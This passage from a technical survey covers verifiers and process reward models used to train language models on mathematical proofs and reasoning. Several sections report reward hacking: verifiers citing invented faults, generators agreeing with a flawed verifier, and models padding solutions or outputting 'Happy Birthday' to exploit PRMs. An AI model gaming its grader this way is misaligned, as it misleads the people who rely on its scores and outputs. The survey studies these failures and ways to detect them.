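This reward depends only on the verifier's score, so a verifier can earn it with a mistaken criticism. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but objects to a valid step instead earns the full reward. Its scores might still be useful for ranking proofs, but anyone revising a proof from its comments would be fixing the wrong thing.

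To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check the verifier's analyses, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated analyses on the same three-point scale, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its rating then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the analysis

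Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported only by invented faults now receives no reward. The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the true improvement could be smaller.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward on university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their 35-billion-parameter verifier rejected 51.6% of flawed proofs before training, 67.3% after RL that rewarded only the verdict, and 72.1% after RL that also rewarded the reasons. Both kinds of training also reduced the share of valid proofs it accepted, from 76% to about 66%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the advantage of rewarding the reasons is a few proofs at most. The model that graded the reasons could compare them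 with an expert's analysis, so its task was much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Once DeepSeek had the verifier, it could train a generator to write proofs. But when Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it did not judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

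They therefore had the generator follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the generator gives itself, and m the quality rating of the self-assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

The table gives the reward when the self-assessment is of the highest quality (m = 1).

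| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The generator receives a reward of 1 if its proof is correct and it rates the proof as correct. If the proof fails, the reward is up to 0.24 when the generator rates it as failed and 0 when it rates it as perfect. For a half-correct proof, the reward is 0.62 if the rating is accurate and 0.50 if it is too high or too low.

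A better proof always earns a higher reward than a worse one, however accurately the generator assesses each. For example, a correct proof that the generator wrongly rates as worthless earns 0.76, more than any half-correct proof can. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the generator to write a bad proof on purpose and then grade it accurately, whereas rewards for improvement led some models to begin with deliberate mistakes.

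This reward gives the generator little reason to report intermediate confidence, though. Suppose the verifier will score a proof either 1 or 0, and the generator estimates the probability of a 1 as p. Claiming 1 gives an expected reward of p, and claiming 0 gives 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), or 0.24 + 0.52p. The two are equal at p = 0.5. A generator that is 51% sure of its proof should therefore claim 1, just as it would if it were 99% sure. Claiming 0.5 never gives a higher expected reward than the better of these two claims.

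"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, since s is the verifier's score and training gives the generator no separate signal of whether the proof is valid. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a generator that also misses or conceals it gets a reward of 1, while one that finds the flaw and gives itself 0 gets 0.76. Training can therefore make self-assessment only about as truthful as the verifier is accurate.

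### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs harder examples to keep up. Having experts score them all would be slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm the fault.
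3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
4. Any remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

The idea is that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated attempts make finding one more likely. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

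The procedure is weakest when the verifier never notices a flaw in a proof. The procedure then labels that proof as perfect, and the next verifier learns from the label.

In each training round, DeepSeek first improved the verifier and then trained the generator from a copy of the verifier. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The finished generator could therefore also act as a verifier, and a single model did both jobs in the contest experiments.

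### Results and the search behind them

Shao and colleagues first let the model revise its own proofs of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It stopped when it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Allowing more attempts improved the average proof, and proofs that the model rated highly were better than the rest. However, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs, and the generator had been trained to agree with earlier versions of that verifier.

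The contest results are stronger evidence, because human experts graded the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, where the best human score was 90. It also solved four of six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth.

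These scores depended on a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones in which it had found faults, and wrote a revision for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds. Running all 16 rounds on one problem would have required about 8,000 proofs and, at 64 analyses each, roughly half a million analyses.

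Requiring a proof to pass all 64 analyses can catch flaws that most of them miss, but it can also reject valid proofs. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. If each has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a valid proof, that proof passes all 64 only about 53% of the time. If the model consistently misses a particular flaw, the analyses are not independent, and running more of them will not help.

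The contest results show that the whole system works. Shao and colleagues did not compare this model with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much of the system's success came from teaching the generator to judge itself.

### Later systems with the same design

DeepSeek soon used these techniques in a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its Speciale version reached the gold-medal threshold on the IMO 2025 problems. NVIDIA then used Speciale to write training examples for a far smaller model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on data that included about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them. The model scored 35 out of 42 on the same olympiad, using a similar cycle of writing, verifying and revising. A co-author who had won an IMO gold medal graded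 most of the proofs, and a language model graded one that was hard for a person to check.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the idea beyond mathematics. For tasks that a program can't grade, DeepSeek stopped training separate reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model in training grades its own responses against written criteria, and RL improves its grading and its answering together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human ratings, but the report does not measure the effect of this change.

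The most detailed recent report, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), comes from another NVIDIA group. It describes a system built from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. The first was the ordinary release. The second was fine-tuned on about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and verifying proofs, and of checking verifications. The third was trained with RL to write proofs. The system officially took part in the IMO in July 2026 and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

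For the RL version, Moshkov and colleagues followed the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward but raised the weight on the proof from 0.76 to 1 and lowered the weight on the self-assessment from 0.24 to 0. They do not explain why, but their search judged every proof in separate calls, so they had little need for a generator that assesses itself honestly in the same response. The RL version did best of the three when each worked alone on 30 development problems, earning 180 points out of 210, compared with 165 for the fine-tuned version and 162 for the ordinary one. There was no version with the self-assessment reward for comparison.

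This search was also large, starting with 384 proofs per problem and 16 judgements of each proof. The whole competition run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours, although the system had found all six proofs it submitted within the first third of that computing time.

### How reliable the verifiers are

Kong and colleagues measured how well leading models of mid-2026 judge proofs. Experts examined 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral levels, and the models had to accept the valid ones, reject the flawed ones and give their reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones. It gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 55.1% of the flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of flawed ones.

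DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score (65.1), which combines both rates and takes the reasons into account. GPT-5.5 scored 64.9, even though it was clearly better at writing proofs. This is consistent with DeepSeek's joint training having improved V4's judgement, but many other differences between the two models could also explain it.

Kong and colleagues also compared writing and judging on 31 problems that appeared in both parts of their benchmark. Across 11 models, skill at writing proofs had only a weak rank correlation with overall skill at judging them (0.21). Better writers were stricter judges, rejecting more of the flawed proofs (0.78) but also tending to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something minor as a serious fault.

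The Nemotron versions show the same pattern within one family of models. Moshkov and colleagues had them judge 300 proofs from their search and treated the verdict of a jury of three other companies' models as correct. A proof passed only if every judgement gave it full marks.

| Judges | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version, 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
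| RL version, 8 judgements | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and fine-tuned versions, 16 judgements | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The RL version was trained only to write proofs, yet it graded them much more strictly than the ordinary version. It accepted fewer wrong proofs but rejected nearly three times as many correct ones. For the competition, Moshkov and colleagues chose the strictest pair in the table, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted.

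Strict grading doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake. By the end of the competition, the system's own verifiers estimated its score at about 32 points. The outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 reached about the same total when it graded the proofs afterwards. The official score was 30, and the whole difference came from two problems on which both groups gave too much credit.

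A proof for one of the development problems is a clearer case. It passed all 16 judgements in the search and eight more from the ordinary version, but it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. If the verifier made this mistake, a generator would receive the full DeepSeekMath-V2 reward for writing such a proof and calling it perfect.

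## Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, typically a line or a paragraph, whereas DeepSeek's proof verifier gives one score to a whole proof. The PRM takes a problem and the solution up to some point as input, and usually outputs the probability that the latest step is correct.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model must find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its first two steps correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and the final answer is wrong. An outcome reward gives the whole solution 0, including the two correct steps. A good PRM would give the third step a low score, indicating where to start again.

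Outcome rewards also miss errors when the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics check solutions from 12 open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two collections of harder competition problems. RL on final answers would reinforce the wrong steps in these solutions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

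### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K. The model got 16.6% of answers wrong when trained on final answers alone and 14.8% wrong when trained on solutions written by people. In both cases, a reward model helped choose among 96 attempts.

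The models differed more in their reasoning than in their answers. When RL rewarded only the final answer, at least 12.4% of the right answers had a wrong step in their reasoning. For the best model trained with step-by-step feedback, the figure was 3.8%. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

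Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on final-answer labels gave scores that agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with those labels. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, where the problems are easy.

About six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more data. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method.

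Most of the solutions the labelers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM must have missed at least one error in each of these, which made them especially useful to label. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way helped about as much as having 2.6 times as much data.

Lightman and colleagues then used the PRM to choose among finished solutions, which is called best-of-N. The model writes N solutions, the PRM scores each one by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, and the highest-scoring solution is taken as the answer. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew as N increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8%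 for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they used their large PRM to label identical data for smaller models. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. They argue that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the solution wrong and more from labels that show where the error is. They did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result applies to choosing answers, not to learning to write better ones.

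### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and even experts find it difficult to label solutions to hard problems. ProcessBench's annotators could consult reference solutions, but Zheng and colleagues still discarded about 30% of the annotated solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed on the first error.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a model that finishes partial solutions. From each step, the model writes several continuations, and a program checks how many reach the known answer. The soft label for the step is the share that do. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each point in a three-step solution, with these results:

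| Continuing after | Successes | Soft label | Hard label | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | – |
| Step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | −0.125 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.5 |

Something probably went wrong at step 3, but its hard label is still "correct". The counts don't show whether step 3 contains an error that the model corrected in one continuation, or is a valid step towards a method that the model usually gets wrong.

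A hard label can mark a valid step as wrong or a faulty step as correct. On a difficult problem, a model might have only a 5% chance of finishing correctly from a valid step. All eight continuations would then fail about 66% of the time, giving the step a label of 0. A faulty step gets a label of 1 if any continuation repairs the error. Hard labels may therefore become less reliable as models get better at correcting themselves.

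Math-Shepherd checked 160 grade-school math steps by hand and found that the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations. More continuations made the labels less accurate, apparently because they gave a wrong step more chances to lead to the right answer. RL with a PRM trained on these labels still raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for RL with an outcome reward model.

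Sampling from every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half, then repeats. For a 16-step solution, with eight continuations sampled at a time, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for further errors.

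Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million labels this way. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the PRM weighted a vote over many answers. The 51% was measured without voting, so the gain includes any improvement an unweighted vote would have produced.

### The chance of success is not validity

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the labels matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sampled labels, on labels from a larger Qwen model that judged each step in writing, and on OpenAI's human labels.

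They measured best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven tests, and performance on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions. For each solution, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that marks every step correct, or every step wrong, scores close to zero.

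| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Written judgements by a model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, although it had fewer labels and they covered only MATH problems. The three PRMs ranked in the opposite order in best-of-8, but the differences were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Still, one would expect a reversal if sampled labels teach a PRM to predict the final answer. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so it can penalise a PRM for rejecting a right answer reached through a wrong step.

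The clearest evidence comes from 259 Omni-MATH solutions that have right answers but contain wrong steps. The Qwen model found the error in 1.2% of them after training on Math-Shepherd's labels, and in 28.2% after training on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues improved on both automatic methods, sampling and the model's written judgement, by combining them. They kept a solution only if both methods located the first error at the same step, which removed about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the filtered labels found 56.0% of the errors in the 259 solutions. It scored 73.5 overall on ProcessBench, and its best-of-8 score of 67.6% also beat the majority vote.

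Sampling therefore has some value as a check on labels from another source. If it has to be the only source of labels, Zhang and colleagues recommend marking a step as wrong only when all eight continuations fail. Stricter thresholds, which would have caught step 3 in the table of continuations, made their PRMs worse on both measures.

### Rewarding progress

For Zhang and colleagues, it is a defect that sampled labels measure future success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure exactly that, because the aim of training is to reach right answers. A model may need a trivial, repetitive or even incorrect step on the way to one. They reward the change that a step makes:

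progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

This value, shown in the last column of the table of continuations, separates the quality of a step from the quality of what came before. Setlur and colleagues describe a search that must choose between two steps. One lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and the other raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. If the search ranks steps only by the chance of success after each one, it can keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one.

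Rewarding progress also gives credit for corrections, which the human labels did not. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues collected no labels beyond that point. A sentence that catches the mistake would therefore be labelled incorrect in the first dataset and have no label in the second. Under a progress reward, a correction that raises the chance of success from 0.125 back to 0.75 earns 0.625. A model gains nothing by making the mistake on purpose, because the reward it loses through the mistake cancels the reward it earns by correcting it.

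The progress reward depends on which model's chance of success is measured. If it is the model in training, the reward adds nothing, because on average RL on final answers already produces the same update. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the chance of success of a different model, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can recover from any step and a very weak one can't succeed from any, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

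One suitable prover is the same model with a few extra tries. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 5% to 15%. If the prover has four tries and succeeds if any is right, its chance rises from 19% to 48%, so the step scores 0.29. With 64 tries, the chance would rise only from 96% to nearly 100%, and the step would score about 0.04.

Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this progress and tested them with Google's Gemma 2 models. Searching with these predictions was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished answers with an outcome reward model. In RL, adding them to the final-answer reward raised accuracy by over 6% and let the model reach a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%.

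### Step scores without step labels

Another approach dispenses with step labels entirely. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), trains a language model to judge whole answers in a form that splits into a score for every token:

score of a token = β · log(p / p_ref)

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives the token, p_ref is the probability from a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant. An answer's score is the sum of its token scores, and training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Each token's score then acts as an estimate of how much that token changed the answer's chance of being right, so it is closer to a progress reward than to a judgement of validity. Because this training needs only final-answer labels, PRIME can keep updating the reward model on fresh answers during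 RL.

Scores obtained this way are poor at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs based on the same idea, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, well below the 56.5 reached with human labels. Such scores may still be useful for RL, where a rough signal about progress may be enough.

### From a low score to a correction

Ranking finished answers only selects among existing solutions and doesn't correct them. A PRM can act earlier by guiding a search. In beam search, the model generates several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, and the PRM's scores determine which results to keep. This may remove an error before the model builds on it, but the PRM has to be good enough. Uesato and colleagues got slightly more wrong answers when they chose after every step than when they ranked whole solutions.

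The most direct way to use step scores for correction is to restart from the step with the lowest score. The model keeps everything before that step, discards the rest and writes a new ending. In ordinary revision, models often copy their first answer, and restarting avoids this by removing the faulty text. However, the model never has to recognise its mistake, and it may make the same one again.

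In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to test a new source of labels. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. Deng and colleagues found that steps tend to be more reliable when the router gives high probability to the experts it selects, especially early in the step, and when this probability varies little from token to token. They combined these measurements into a confidence score and trained an ordinary PRM to predict it. Producing the labels requires no human annotators, extra continuations or known answers.

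They compared this PRM with one trained on sampled continuations, using the same restart procedure for both. The figures are averages over six tests covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, logic and instruction following.

| Model being corrected | No restart | PRM from sampled continuations | PRM from expert routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 56.5 | 58.9 |

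These are net gains. The procedure restarts right answers as well as wrong ones, so the averages do not show separately how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it turns a right answer wrong.

Deng and colleagues also applied the routing score directly to wrong solutions from three small mixture-of-experts models. They sampled new endings from every step to find which restart worked best. The step chosen by routing score was a best one 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a step chosen at random. The random figure may be so high because several steps were often equally good places to restart. Despite the small difference, restarts chosen by routing score raised accuracy clearly more than random restarts did.

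### PRMs against prompted critics

In the ProcessBench paper of December 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that existing open PRMs did worse than both general language models prompted to criticise each step and a Qwen model fine-tuned on OpenAI's human labels. The PRMs, most of which were trained on sampled labels, did especially badly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Later PRMs have closed much of the gap.

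| Model | Kind | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM, sampled labels | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B | PRM | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B on OpenAI's data | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted critic | 61.9 |
| ScalePRM 14B | PRM, labels from repeated judgements | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted critic, trained to reason | 71.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM, 7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
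| Zhang and colleagues' PRM, 72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | prompted critic, trained to reason | 87.9 |

None of these PRMs matches o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and current reasoning models are far stronger. Small PRMs are still useful mainly because they need less compute, since an ordinary one can score all the steps in a single pass without generating text.

ScalePRM, by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), is a generative process reward model (PRM), which writes its verdicts as text and can explain its reasoning before giving them. Its training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. A majority vote then decided whether each step was correct. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single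 check.

Labels from the vote led to a better PRM (67.5) than labels from a model that could see the right answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer biases that model, so it excuses bad steps when the final answer is right and faults good steps when it is wrong. Sampled labels have a similar weakness.

They also used their PRMs as the reward in RL. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 47.4% over six mathematics tests when trained with a PRM that explained its verdicts, 44.1% with one that did not, and 43.9% with a reward based on the known answers. Although the explaining PRM made mistakes, it led to better results than the known answers did, possibly because it withheld reward from right answers with bad reasoning. The reward was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, so this result is little evidence about the value of rewarding individual steps. In a separate comparison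 on three of the tests, crediting only the steps whose verdicts matched the overall verdict raised accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0%.

The process reward model (PRM) that generated explanations was the better reward in training, even though it scored lower on ProcessBench (65.7), which tests how well a model finds the first error. A PRM's ability to find the first error therefore doesn't fully predict how useful it will be in training.

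Good step labels still seem to matter for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench. The PRM by Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on a much larger set of step labels, still had the best overall score.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and decided against them. It reported that they can help rank answers or guide a search, but that their benefit in large-scale RL was too small to justify the extra computation. It gave three reasons.

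One difficulty is defining a step in general reasoning. Later work has mostly avoided this problem. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions into paragraphs of similar scope, and Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to mark its steps. PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't need a definition of a step. These methods don't settle how to score the long reasoning of a model like R1, which may try an idea, reject it and go back. The rules of ProcessBench count a wrong step as an error even if the model later withdraws it, but the step may have been a useful attempt.

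DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels did not scale. Later work has answered this objection better than the others. Filtering sampled labels and voting over repeated judgements have both produced PRMs that score higher on ProcessBench than those trained on OpenAI's human labels. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, where people can identify the wrong step with some confidence.

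The remaining reason is that a learned PRM is vulnerable to reward hacking, and retraining it to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the process. PRIME makes retraining easier because it needs only final answers, but it does not eliminate reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues had to add rules about the format and number of steps to stop their models from exploiting the PRM.

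## How models learn to please the grader

DeepSeek's worry that a model will exploit its PRM applies to all learned graders, including proof verifiers and models that grade their own work. Any grader trained on a limited set of answers will overrate some bad ones. This may matter little when the grader ranks a few finished answers. But in RL the model writes many thousands of answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely whether or not they deserve their scores. If the model can easily reproduce whatever the grader overrates, it will do so more often as training continues. This is called reward hacking. The reward rises, but the model gets no better at what the reward was meant to measure.

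A rising reward can mean that the model is improving or that it is exploiting the grader. Telling the two apart requires a second measure that isn't used in training, such as accuracy against known answers, a different grader's scores or human ratings. If the reward rises while the second measure stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the grader.

### Adding up the scores of steps

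Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of how models learn to please the grader. In *Stop Summation*, they trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a process reward model (PRM) as the grader.

Training with a PRM requires a rule for combining the step scores. Standard RL credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a sum of 2.0. If the model adds five safe but useless steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 6.5, although the faulty step is still there. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, it stays at 0.2.

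Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, closely approximates this minimum with a weighted sum that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. At the setting they used in training, the five extra steps would raise the reward only from 0.201 to 0.204.

In one training example, three steps of planning are followed by six of calculation, and the final answer is wrong. The process reward model gave the planning steps high scores and several of the calculations negative ones. Summing the scores gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training would make them more likely even though the solution failed. Using the minimum score instead gave all nine steps negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most.

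Models trained on the sum of step scores learned to write a plan without solving the problem, because this earned high scores and avoided low ones. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy over five tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training on the minimum step score instead raised accuracy to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers. Training with the process reward model (PRM) also reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many training steps as training on known answers.

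The minimum rule delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's scores rose. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

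The three-step example suggests why. The minimum rule removes the gain from adding safe steps but increases the gain from leaving out risky ones. Deleting the faulty step lowers the sum from 2.0 to 1.8 but raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.9.

Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training with the minimum rule stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of that advantage came from one test of 40 problems. On the other four tests, the average scores for the three kinds of reward were within a point of each other. But with the other two models, the mixture scored 2.7 and 3.8 points higher than training with known answers for every problem. Training with the sum rule collapsed just as early with the same tenth of known answers as without them.

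### Using step scores only where answers give no signal

When rewards come from checking sampled answers against known ones, GRPO gets no signal from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

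VeriGate uses the PRM's step scores only when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. It gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onward and compares this sum with the average for the question. If the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, training follows the known answer as usual, so the PRM's scores never determine whether a right answer is preferred to a wrong one.

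Agrawal and colleagues also tried using the PRM without this gate and using a simpler reward that multiplies the step scores to give one score for the whole answer. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six tests, calculated from their figures.

| How the step scores count | On every question | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward for the answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
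| Summed from each step onward | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO, with no PRM, averaged 24.8%. Both uses of the PRM scored below that without the gate and above it with the gate. The gate made much more difference than the way of combining scores. The overall gains were modest. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative gains, which correspond to 3.0 and 1.6 points of accuracy. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that also uses no PRM, reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

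VeriGate still adds up step scores, the practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for the collapse they observed. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their comparison cancels any change that shifts or rescales all the sums for a question equally. Padding raises the sums only in the padded answer, so the proof does not cover it. The gate therefore probably provides most of the protection, and the drop to 21.7% without it also suggests this.

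To check for hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored outputs with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, that was not used in training. The model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM it had trained with and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Most of the first model's high score was evidently specific to the PRM it had trained with. They also interpret VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning, but this is less certain because both models got fewer than 2% of the final answers right in this comparison.

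### Which errors in a grader do harm

Every learned grader makes errors, so it would help to know which ones to worry about. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by citing features of the case, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features' values.

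The true score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of cited features that matter, and the share of a smallest sufficient set of features that the model cites. Penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision are then subtracted. Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B against graders that each had one deliberate fault. The exact program also scored every output, but its scores were not used in training. The model started at 0.731 on rules outside the training set. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

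| Grader used in training | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall | Checks only that the needed features are cited | 0.692 |
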